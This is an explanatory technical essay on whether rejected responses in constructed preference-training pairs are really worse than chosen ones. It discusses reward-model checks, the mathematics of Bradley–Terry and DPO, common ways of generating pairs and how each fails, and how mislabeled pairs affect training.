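# Checking with reward models that generated rejected responses are worse than the preferred ones

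## Preference pairs, reward models and the assumption to be tested

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, then learns to follow instructions from example answers. Preference training often follows, in which the model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, a chosen response $y_c$ labeled "better" and a rejected response $y_r$ labeled "worse".

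In many preference datasets, nobody has compared the two responses in a pair. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" depend on how a program produced each response, so it is an assumption that the rejected ones are worse. This assumption is fairly easy to test because companies and research groups have published reward models, which give a response a score that should predict which answers people prefer.

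### Where the label comes from

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with the condition that each sentence must start with the letter g. With the full prompt, the language model GPT-4.5-Preview returned a poem whose four sentences open with "Golden", "Gentle", "Glass-bound" and "Graceful". Without the condition, it returned a poem whose three sentences open with "In", "Its" and "In". The full prompt and the two poems together form a preference pair, with the first poem as $y_c$ and the second as $y_r$.

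Writing that label required no reading of either poem. It is a label by construction: it follows from how the two responses came about, with no one comparing them. (Lambert did read them, and remarks that the second poem also turned out to be the weaker one. A script that makes a hundred thousand such pairs includes no such step.)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for human labelling, in which a model answers each prompt twice and a person looks at both answers and picks one. If a labeller had compared the goldfish poems, their judgement might have been hasty or mistaken, but it would have depended on what the poems contain, whereas a label by construction depends only on the recipe, whatever the two responses say.

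A third source of labels is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare responses. The judge prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, instructs the model to act impartially, explain its comparison, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. LLM judges have their own biases, but they examine the responses before labeling them, so their labels are not labels by construction.

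Developers construct preference pairs mostly because it is cheaper than collecting human data. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs roughly \$500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks, while generating pairs with a script costs only the computing time. The developers of the openly released models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The larger model almost certainly writes better answers on average, but its answer to a given prompt may not be better. For example, both models would probably name the capital of France correctly.

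Even a careful dataset can mix checked and unchecked labels. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models in which each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses. For the part on factual accuracy, they had two LLM judges rate each response independently and kept a label only where both agreed. For the part called Focus, they had a language model rewrite the user's prompt slightly and used answers to the altered prompt as the rejected responses, since these would miss the point of the original. They verified by hand that this method worked but did not check every instance. That is a defensible way to save effort, but it means that individual Focus labels are correct only if the method worked in each case.

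### Worse by which standard

The assumption to be tested is that, in each pair, $y_r$ is worse than $y_c$ by the standard the model is meant to learn from the data. The standard matters because "worse" can mean at least three things, and a pair can satisfy one meaning while violating another.

"Worse" can mean lower general quality, so that a typical user who saw both responses would like $y_r$ less. It can also mean worse on a single target attribute, such as obedience to a formatting rule, politeness or brevity. The goldfish pair is of this kind, because it is meant to teach the model to respect the condition about the letter g, which the second poem clearly fails. The pair is correctly ordered even though a reader who ignored the condition might prefer the second poem.

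Malik and colleagues encountered this gap between attribute and quality when they built their section on precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". A program can verify whether a response obeys such an instruction, but a response that obeys may be worse in every other way. They therefore also checked each example by hand to make sure that following the instruction had not made the chosen response worse. Without that second check, a dataset may well contain pairs in which the chosen response is better on the attribute but worse overall.

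The remaining reading is that $y_r$ is factually wrong. Unlike the others, this reading requires no comparison, since a response is true or false on its own. Lambert stresses that the chosen response in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If $y_c$ contains two errors and $y_r$ contains five, the order is right if the goal is fewer mistakes, but the pair does not contrast a true answer with a false one. When a dry, correct answer is paired with a fluent, invented one, the correct answer is better on the factual reading, but a casual reader may prefer the invented one.

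How much a reward model can help depends on what "worse" means. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer in Malik and colleagues' results, picked the right response out of four for 98.4% of the Focus prompts, 84.6% of the factual ones and 66.3% of those with precise instructions, where guessing would give 25%. These subsets also differ in difficulty, so the gap does not come only from the meaning of "worse". Still, anyone who relied on the Focus figure when checking a dataset of formatting rules would expect far too much accuracy.

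Sometimes neither response is better. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", and RewardBench 2 has a section for such questions. A pair with these two answers has an arbitrary label. It violates the assumption that the rejected response is worse, but it is not "wrongly ordered", a term used from here on only for pairs whose rejected response is better by the intended standard.

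### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Strengths are awkward to work with because they must stay positive, so one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ can be any number. Dividing numerator and denominator by $e^{r_i}$ then gives, for two responses to a prompt,

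$$P(y_c \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The difference $r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$ is the reward margin.

To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then train it on pairs whose order somebody has already judged, by minimising

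$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is accurate and takes some of the mystery out of it.

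Suppose a trained reward model gives the chosen response 2.1 and the rejected one 0.9. The reward margin is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)\approx 0.77$. During training, this pair would contribute a loss of about 0.26. If the labels were swapped, it would contribute about 1.46.

A positive margin means that the reward model agrees with the label, and a negative one means that it disagrees. The check is informative only because the reward model learned from other comparisons. If its training data included the same constructed pairs, it may have learned only how the pairs were constructed. This is why an off-the-shelf reward model is useful here, meaning a published model that is used unchanged and was not trained for the dataset being checked.

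*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists another weakness of Bradley–Terry rewards: they combine helpfulness, safety and accuracy into a single scalar, so a safe but unhelpful response gets a score that trades one against the other. A negative margin on the goldfish pair therefore doesn't show whether the reward model failed to detect the letter condition, or detected it but scored the second poem higher for its other merits.

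### What the numbers mean

The figure of 0.77 is a probability only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that people prefer the higher-scoring response in about 77% of pairs with a margin near 1.2. Training encourages calibration on the training data but does not guarantee it on a new dataset.

*WildReward* (2026) introduces a reward model trained on users' reactions in real conversations and tests the property. The test replaces $\sigma(\text{margin})$ with $\sigma(a\cdot\text{margin}+b)$, fits $a$ and $b$ on half of the pairs in a benchmark, and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy on the other half. After this correction, the average gap was 8.81 percentage points for ArmoRM, an older published reward model, and 2.76 for WildReward. If a fit gave $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, the margin of 1.2 from the worked case would correspond to a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.77.

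A single score is even less informative. If we add 100 to every score the model gives on the goldfish prompt, the two responses score 102.1 and 100.9, but the margin is still 1.2, so the probability and the training loss don't change. The same is true if the shift differs from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and note that equivalent functions give identical preference probabilities. Training on pairs therefore cannot determine how high the scores on one prompt should be relative to those on another.

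So a response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another, and a rule such as "discard every rejected response that scores above 2" has no basis. *WildReward* provides some direct evidence of this problem from a test on 948 conversations in which users had reacted well or badly to an answer. The test measured how reliably the well-received answers scored above the badly received ones across all prompts together. Conventional reward models trained on pairs did markedly worse than WildReward, which was trained on ratings on a common scale. The margin between two responses to the same prompt is unaffected, because $f(x)$ cancels in the subtraction.

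Only the sign of the margin, that is, which response scores higher, is comparable between reward models; its size is not. Each model has its own offsets and its own spread of scores, and the spread depends on the data and the exact loss. For instance, Meta's developers trained the Llama 2 reward models with a loss that subtracts an extra amount from the reward difference when annotators had a strong preference, which pushes the scores of such pairs further apart. They dropped this term for Llama 3. WildReward differs more, since its scores come from probabilities and do not follow the Bradley–Terry scale at all. About half of the pairs had a score difference above 0.2, and the model ordered 87% of those correctly. In a calibrated Bradley–Terry model, a margin of exactly 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.55 that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The 87% is an average over all margins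 above the threshold, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the scales plainly differ.

### The DPO loss takes the order as given

Many developers who use constructed pairs train with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big]\Big),\qquad h(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

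The loss is an average over all $N$ pairs in the dataset. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before preference training. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the reference. The logarithm $h(x,y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began.

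The formula has the same form as the loss for a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by finding the language model that gets the highest reward while staying close to the reference, then solving for the reward in terms of that model. The solution includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels because the loss uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards.

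At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$, whether or not it is labelled correctly. If after some steps the logarithms are 2 for the first goldfish poem and −1 for the second, with $\beta=0.1$, the expression inside the sigmoid is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. Swapping the labels raises the loss to 0.85, although the poems and the model's probabilities are the same. The label only determines which response comes before the minus sign and which comes after, and nothing else in the formula depends on which poem is better.

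In their derivation, Rafailov and colleagues assume that the pairs are a sample of human preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. When a recipe determines which response is labelled as preferred, that assumption needs separate support, which the loss cannot provide.

Each training step follows a gradient that raises the probability of $y_c$ and lowers that of $y_r$. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c))$, where $\hat r$ stands for $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This weight exceeds one half when the model in training ranks the rejected response higher. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a higher weight when the reward estimate is wrong, but "wrong" can only mean that the estimate conflicts with the label. If the label is wrong and the model's ranking is right, the pair still gets the larger weight.

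## How rejected responses are made and how each method fails

When a response is labeled as rejected because of how it was made, how often the label is wrong depends on the method. Most methods either get a model to write a poor answer or spoil a good one afterwards, and each has a reason why the result should be worse. That reason usually holds on average over many prompts, but the label on a preference pair is correct only if the rejected response is worse for that particular prompt.

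### Contrasting prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conversation that awaits the assistant's next reply. A script turns it into a positive prompt $p_+$ and a negative prompt $p_-$, which differ only in a short description in parentheses before the colon in "Assistant:". For harmlessness, $p_+$ describes the reply as harmless and $p_-$ describes it as harmful. The same language model answers both prompts. The answer to $p_+$ becomes $y_c$ and the answer to $p_-$ becomes $y_r$.

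In one of their examples, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Given $p_+$, the model calls this a bad idea and warns of the consequences, while given $p_-$, it urges the user to go ahead. When the model answers the plain prompt twice, it helps the user both times, yet an LLM judge clearly prefers one of the answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is better to create a difference between the answers beforehand than to ask a weak judge to find one.

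The construction fails when the description in parentheses doesn't change the answer. If the conversation is about how to season fish, a "harmful" answer and a "harmless" one may list the same herbs. Sampling is also random, so the model sometimes writes a poor answer to $p_+$ and a decent one to $p_-$.

Yang and colleagues used an early version of the reward-model check to measure how often the two responses in a pair were labeled in the right order. They trained a separate reward model on human preferences for the same kinds of conversation and counted how often its rankings matched the constructed labels. For pairs written by LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, its rankings matched 54% of the harmlessness labels and 68% of the helpfulness labels. For pairs written by the 30-billion-parameter version, they matched 60% and 74%. Labels from an LLM judge matched less often in all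 four cases, at 44% to 66%.

Some of the remaining 26% to 46% of pairs are correctly ordered, because the reward model makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues also caution that the human annotators' instructions may not have matched their own prompts. Still, 54% is close to chance. Training on those pairs helped anyway. Human raters gave the trained 7B model an average harmlessness score of 5.44, against 3.56 for the untrained one. This may be because many of the labels that the reward model disputed were right, or because a small majority of correct labels is enough to learn from. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

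These were base models from early 2023, with no training in following instructions. A current model would respond to the description more reliably, but it might refuse to write anything harmful, and the pair would then consist of two refusals.

### The label-accuracy argument

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why contrasting prompts can work better than an LLM judge. Each response has a true value for an attribute such as harmlessness. These values are normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the prompt and a standard deviation of 1. The judge estimates each value with an independent error, also of standard deviation 1, and picks the response with the higher estimate. If both responses come from the same prompt, the judge is right 75% of the time. For pairs whose true values differ by at most 0.2, it is right only 52.8% of the time, because its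 errors are usually much larger than the difference.

With contrasting prompts there is no judge, and accuracy depends on how far apart the prompts push the two means. Suppose the chosen responses have mean $\mu_+$, the rejected ones have mean $\mu_-$, and both are normal with the same spread $s$. (The usual letter for a spread is $\sigma$, which already stands for the sigmoid function here.) If the two responses are independent, the difference between their values is normal with mean $\mu_+-\mu_-$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. The label is right when this difference is positive, so

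$$P(\text{label correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The following values come from this formula and the same normal assumption.

| Gap $\mu_+-\mu_-$ | Correct labels | Close pairs (values within $0.2s$) | Correct labels among close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| $1s$ | 76% | 9% | 52.5% |
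| $2s$ | 92% | 4% | 55% |
| $3s$ | 98% | 1% | 57.4% |

A gap of about $0.95s$ is enough to match the judge's 75%. At a gap of $1s$, about 24,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 would be in the wrong order, and at $2s$ about 8,000. The measured agreement of 54% to 74% corresponds to gaps between $0.14s$ and $0.91s$. The true gaps were probably larger, since errors by the reward model tend to pull agreement towards 50%.

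The last column shows that with a gap of $3s$, the label on a close pair is right 57.4% of the time, which is better than chance. Yang and colleagues obtained this figure by simulating $10^8$ pairs. A close pair arises only when the chosen response is unusually bad, the rejected one is unusually good, or both. The responses must be slightly more unusual to form a reversed pair than a correctly ordered pair with the same distance between its values, so reversed pairs are rarer.

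Some of these assumptions are optimistic. Exact ties never happen under a normal distribution, but two correct answers to a short factual question are equally good. Equal spreads are also doubtful, because a negative prompt may produce anything from a refusal to a rant. If the spreads differ, $\sqrt{s_+^2+s_-^2}$ replaces $s\sqrt2$, and a negative prompt whose responses vary widely in quality can lower accuracy even if the means do not change.

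### Asking for a low score, and the cost of easy pairs

Pairs with a very large gap in quality have nearly perfect labels but teach the model little. If every rejected response were gibberish, any reward model would agree with almost every label, but the trained model would learn only to avoid gibberish, which it presumably did already. In DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks towards zero as the model ranks the pair correctly by a growing margin, so easy pairs soon stop contributing.

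In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses adjustable. They asked the model for a "top-notch response" that merits 10 out of 10 as the chosen response, and a "good response" that merits a lower score as the rejected one. They set the lower score at 3 in the first round of training, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. The rejected response should be worse because the model has learned roughly what separates a mediocre answer from an excellent one.

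They used Mistral-7B to test whether the narrowing gap mattered, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of a fixed opponent. With the requested score held at 3, the length-adjusted win rates after successive rounds were 23.4%, 22.8% and 23.7%. With rising scores, they were 23.4%, 24.2% and 25.9%. This fits the idea that easy pairs stop helping, but a difference of about two points for one model is modest support. By the formula above, each increase in the requested score should also have made more labels wrong.

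To check whether the requested score changed the quality of the responses, Xu and colleagues scored them with Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a published reward model, and found that higher requested scores gave higher average rewards. This is encouraging, but averages don't show which response is better within each pair. Even when two means are one standard deviation apart, 24% of the pairs can be reversed. They also offer a proof that responses requested at the top score are better, but it compares expected values, not individual pairs. It also assumes that requesting a score steers the model towards responses of that true quality, which is still in doubt.

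A model asked for a 3-out-of-10 answer about the capital of France may well fail to write a bad one and just answer "Paris". Chosen responses can also have flaws. Xu and colleagues noticed that a model asked for a perfect answer sometimes opened with a remark such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer", and that GPT-4 gave such outputs lower marks. They filtered these responses out of the training data by pattern matching, but any that slipped through would be chosen responses with a flaw that the rejected ones may lack.

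### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Even when a pair is labeled correctly, the model can learn the wrong lesson if the two responses differ in some irrelevant way. Yang and colleagues' rule is therefore that the prompts $p_+$ and $p_-$ should look as alike as possible, ideally differing in one word, so that the responses differ on the target attribute and as little as possible on anything else. If $p_-$ also asked for a brief reply, for instance, the model would learn to write at length. They advise that keeping the prompts alike often deserves more effort than sharpening the contrast between them.

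Chosen and rejected responses can differ in length even when their prompts are similar. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of generating pairs for training reward models and found that chosen responses tended to be longer than rejected ones, both with contrasting prompts and with its own method. On helpfulness prompts, Yang and colleagues' trained 7B model averaged 118 tokens (word pieces), against 79 for the untrained model. They suggest that longer answers may be more helpful, which is plausible, but we can't tell from token counts alone whether the answers were more helpful or just longer.

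The same construction can teach a trait or a persona. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that is candid about uncertainty, and so labels responses written as "a candid assistant" as preferred over those written as "an overconfident assistant". On a disputed medical question, the candid answer is probably better by any standard. On the boiling point of water at sea level, the candid answer may hedge needlessly, while the overconfident one is correct. Preferring the candid answer there makes sense if the aim is to make hedging a habit, but not if the aim is candor where it is warranted. Because the pair gets the same label under both aims, the developer has to choose between them before checking whether the labels are right.

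### Rescoring the pairs with the same prompts

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, object that contrasting prompts do not guarantee the order, because text generation is random and models sometimes misunderstand instructions. Their method, DLMA, keeps the contrasting prompts but adds a score for each pair:

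$$R=\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_c\mid p_-,x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_r\mid p_-,x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model that wrote the responses assigns to each response under each prompt. Suppose the log-probability of $y_c$ is −40 under $p_+$ and −52 under $p_-$, and the log-probability of $y_r$ is −47 under $p_+$ and −45 under $p_-$. The first term is 12 and the second is −2, so $R$ is 12 − (−2) = 14. A positive score supports the constructed label.

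Liu and colleagues then use the score $R$ in the DPO loss, where a larger $R$ requires the model to separate the two responses further. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained with $R$ won 30% against one trained without it, lost 17% and tied the rest.

The sign of $R$ matched human judgment in about 80% of cases on a sample of 1,000 pairs that the models generated themselves, for both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. When prompted as judges, the same two models agreed with human judgment only 57% and 61% of the time. But on the existing pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, $R$ matched the human labels only 51% and 54% of the time.

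This collapse makes sense once the formula is rearranged:

$$R=\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid p_+,x)\;\pi(y_r\mid p_-,x)}{\pi(y_c\mid p_-,x)\;\pi(y_r\mid p_+,x)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the two responses under the prompts that produced them, and the denominator is their probability with the prompts swapped. So $R$ measures how clearly each response indicates which prompt it came from. For self-generated pairs, the average of $R$ is positive whenever the two prompts lead to different distributions of text, even if they differ only in asking for British or American spelling. $R$ reflects quality only as far as the prompts changed it, and text from elsewhere has no originating prompt to detect.

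Liu and colleagues report that most self-generated pairs scored above zero, so the sign of $R$ mostly matches the label assigned when the pair was constructed. The size of the score is more informative. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred the chosen response in 80% of the pairs with scores above 30, but in only 35% of those with scores from 0 to 10. (Some of the other 65% may be ties rather than reversed pairs.) Part of the 80% must be due to the contrasting prompts. A low score is a good reason to suspect a pair, but a high score is not independent evidence that the order is right.

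### Answering a slightly different question

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) creates preference pairs to train an LLM judge. A language model answers the user's instruction $x$ normally to produce the preferred response $y_c$. It then writes a modified instruction $x'$, closely related to $x$ but different in meaning, and answers that as well as it can. This second answer is stored as the rejected response $y_r$, as if it were a response to $x$.

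The rejected response should be worse because it doesn't answer the question. It should be as polished in style as $y_c$, so that a judge has to read the instruction to tell which is better. The Focus part of RewardBench 2 uses the same idea.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model for a bad answer to the original instruction. The judge trained on those pairs scored 80.7 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The judge trained on altered questions scored 83.8, and before this training, the judge scored 75.4. The deliberately bad answers may have been too easy to spot, or more of those pairs may have been labeled wrongly. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

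This method typically fails when the altered question has the same answer as the original. In a training example from Wang and colleagues, the user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses apply the same formula and arrive at 35%. The judge finds no error in either and prefers the first because "percentage difference" is a more specific term than "percentage calculation". A model trained on this pair would learn little about answering the right question.

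They filter the pairs, but very permissively. The current judge produces 15 verdicts per pair, sampled with some randomness, and the pair stays if at least one of them agrees with the label. If the two responses are equally good and each verdict is a coin toss, the filter removes only about one pair in 32,768. Even if each verdict has a 90% chance of going against the label, the pair stays with probability $1-0.9^{15}\approx 79\%$. The filter is designed to find reasoning that leads to the expected verdict, which the judge can then learn from. It assumes the label is correct and was not designed to check it.

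### Inserting errors into a good answer

A developer can take a good answer and damage it instead of hoping for a bad one. Meta did this for Llama 3's multimodal data in 2024. Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025) used the method in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* for MediPhi, a family of small language models for clinical text. They gave GPT-4o an instruction, an input such as a clinical note, the good output, and one error type drawn at random, and told it to write a version that was "marginally worse" but still seemed reasonable at first glance. This produced 130,852 pairs.

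There is stronger reason to expect $y_r$ to be worse than $y_c$ here than with any method that relies on prompts alone, because $y_r$ is $y_c$ with a known defect. The pair also satisfies the look-alike rule almost automatically, because the two responses share most of their text.

How well the argument works depends on the defect. Corbeil and colleagues use twelve types. Several are plain mistakes, such as false facts, faulty logic and misspellings. A wrong dosage or a misspelled drug name makes a response worse by any standard. But four of the twelve (too many words, too few, uneven detail and poor style) are partly matters of taste. A busy nurse may prefer a shortened discharge summary, for example. Some outputs also leave little room for the defect. It is hard to see what a stylistic issue would be in an extracted list of diagnoses.

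Editing can also fail when the preferred response is itself wrong. If it gives the wrong diagnosis, an edit meant to introduce a factual error may accidentally correct it.

Shen and colleagues generalize the method to improve answers as well as corrupt them. A language model writes a first answer, then rewrites it to be better or worse on named aspects, such as the coverage and accuracy of a summary. The script sets the direction in advance. When the second answer is the improved one, $y_r$ is the unaltered first answer. If that answer was already complete, the "improvement" may consist of padding, in which case the rejected response is better.

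When Shen and colleagues replaced the named aspects with a plain request for a good or bad response, the accuracy of a reward model trained on a mix of human and synthetic pairs fell from 68.0% to 63.7% on a question-answering dataset. Leaving out a later step, in which a language model checks the finished pairs, lowered accuracy by about one point at most across three datasets, and not at all on summarization. This small effect could mean that the labels were nearly all correct, that the checking step missed most of the bad pairs, or that bad pairs did little harm to the reward model's accuracy.

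### Taking the worst of several samples

The last common method needs no special prompt. A model writes several answers to the same question, a reward model or LLM judge scores them, and the script takes a high-scoring one as $y_c$ and a low-scoring one as $y_r$. Shen and colleagues describe West-of-N, a 2024 method that uses the best and worst answers in the pool. As with an LLM judge's verdicts, these labels come from evaluating the answers rather than from how they were generated, but they still rest on the untested assumption that the scorer was right.

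Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored responses also selects for scoring errors. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers and the scorer adds normally distributed noise to each score. The highest and lowest scores will then differ by 2.85 standard deviations of that noise on average. A large gap between the highest and lowest of eight scores is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in quality than the same gap between two answers chosen beforehand. When Shen and colleagues built pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four scored responses per prompt, they kept a pair only if the top and bottom scores differed by at least 1.5. A threshold like this helps if it is well above the range that noise alone would produce.

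A coarse scorer fails in a different way, by giving many answers the same score. When Xu and colleagues had Mistral-7B grade its own answers to about 60,000 prompts, roughly 80% received 4 out of 5. With scores like these, the best and worst answers in many pools would be tied, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. The reward model that picked the pairs also can't be used to check them, because its scores will match every label it created.

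Some developers avoid both scoring and special prompts by generating $y_r$ with a smaller model than the one that generates $y_c$. This method fails when both models get the answer right. Xu and colleagues raise a similar objection to self-play fine-tuning, which pairs a reference answer with the model's own attempt and assumes the attempt is always worse.

| Method | Typical failure | Check that would reveal it |
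|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | Both prompts lead to equivalent answers, or the answers differ mainly in length or tone | Reward margin for each pair; comparison of response lengths |
| Requested low score | The model gives its usual answer despite the low number | Reward margin for each pair, not just the average; search for near-identical responses |
| Altered question | The answer also fits the original question | A judge or person who sees only the original question and may declare a tie |
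| Inserted error | The edit is harmless or an improvement, or the original was already wrong | Agreement rate by error type; a person who reads the edits against the source document |
| Worst of several samples | All samples are equally good and the scorer's noise decides | A second reward model, unrelated to the first scorer |
| Smaller model's answer | Both models answer correctly | Comparison of final answers where a program can verify them |

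## What wrongly ordered pairs do in training and why they go unnoticed

When a pair is wrongly ordered, DPO trains the model to favor the worse response. Whether this harms the finished model depends on how many pairs are wrongly ordered and whether they are scattered across the dataset or concentrated in one kind of prompt. Some developers knowingly train on data with many wrongly ordered pairs and get good results. Models have also learned unintended behaviors from data in which each pair looked fine.

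### How much weight a wrong pair gets

The DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$, the implicit margin, is the expression inside the sigmoid of the loss.

Every pair starts with $m=0$ and a weight of 0.5. Suppose the model then learns from thousands of pairs to favor accurate answers, until a typical accurate answer scores 2 higher than a typical inaccurate one. A pair with the accurate answer as $y_c$ now has $m=2$ and a weight of 0.12. With the labels swapped, the same pair has $m=-2$ and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. Correct pairs therefore have less influence as the model learns them, while wrongly ordered pairs keep pushing it toward inaccurate answers. A margin of 2 is not extreme, since with $\beta=0.1$ it takes a combined log-probability shift of 20, or 0.1 per token if the responses have 200 tokens.

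This may be why long training on noisy labels makes models worse. In *ROPO* (2024), DPO models trained on a summarization dataset with 20% or 40% artificial label errors were generally worse after the second and third passes through the data than after the first. Ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern, so the result is consistent with the argument about weights but doesn't prove it.

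### Scattered errors weaken the lesson, concentrated errors reverse it

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the pairs' content. At the start of training all pairs have equal weight, so swapping a label exactly reverses a pair's contribution. The correct pairs push in the right direction with strength $1-\varepsilon$ and the wrong ones push back with strength $\varepsilon$, which leaves on average $1-2\varepsilon$ of the push that clean labels would give. With 15% errors, 70% is left. Roughly twice as many pairs would restore the ratio of signal to random scatter, since $1/0.7^2\approx 2$.

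Later in training, the weights shift this balance. Take a group of pairs so similar that the model gives the better response the same lead $m$ in all of them. The net push is then proportional to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(m),$$

which reaches zero at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With 15% errors, the lead stops growing at 1.73. It would go on growing if all labels were correct, but it ends up on the right side as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

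Now suppose the errors are concentrated in one type of question. A developer uses the earlier recipe, which prefers a "candid" assistant to an "overconfident" one, to get candor where it is warranted. Disputed questions make up 90% of the data, and only 5% of their labels are wrong. The other 10% of the data is questions with settled answers, where the "candid" response usually hedges for no reason and 70% of the labels are wrong.

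| Prompts | Share of pairs | Wrong labels | Push at the start, relative to clean labels | Lead of the better response at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions | 90% | 5% | +90% | +2.94 |
| Settled questions | 10% | 70% | −40% | −0.85 |
| All | 100% | 11.5% | +77% | |

On settled questions the push goes in the wrong direction, and more data of the same kind would only move the model further that way. The overall error rate does not reveal this. It is only $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times70\%=11.5\%$, which by the formula for scattered errors would weaken the push by less than a quarter.

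The calculation assumes that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. If it couldn't, what it learned from the majority of questions would help offset the wrong labels on the minority. But a language model can easily tell a question about boiling points from one about a contested treatment. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training reward models in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They split the expected loss on each input into a loss against the true label and a loss against wrong labels, weighted by the chance of an error on that input. Where that chance is high, the wrong labels dominate the gradient.

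### Experiments with deliberately swapped labels

To measure the effect of scattered errors, Gao, Alon and Metzler swapped a known share of labels before training on two tasks in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above one half at 45% noise and fell below it when the labels were completely random. Training therefore still pushed the model toward the better responses when noise was close to 50%, as $1-2\varepsilon$ predicts, although performance didn't fall linearly.

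Other experiments differ in how steep a decline they find. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on the Plasma Plan dataset fell only from 83.0% with 10% of labels swapped to 79.6% with 30%. The model had won 47.7% before preference training, so most of the gain remained. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a larger loss for DPO, whose accuracy at ranking pairs dropped from 63.6% to 55.2% as swaps rose from 0% to 40%. The original labels may already have contained errors before any were swapped. If 10% of them were wrong, swapping 40% at random would leave $0.8\times0.2=16\%$ of the push instead of 20%. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes plain DPO as highly sensitive to label errors on a safety dataset with up to 30% of training labels swapped and a clean test set.

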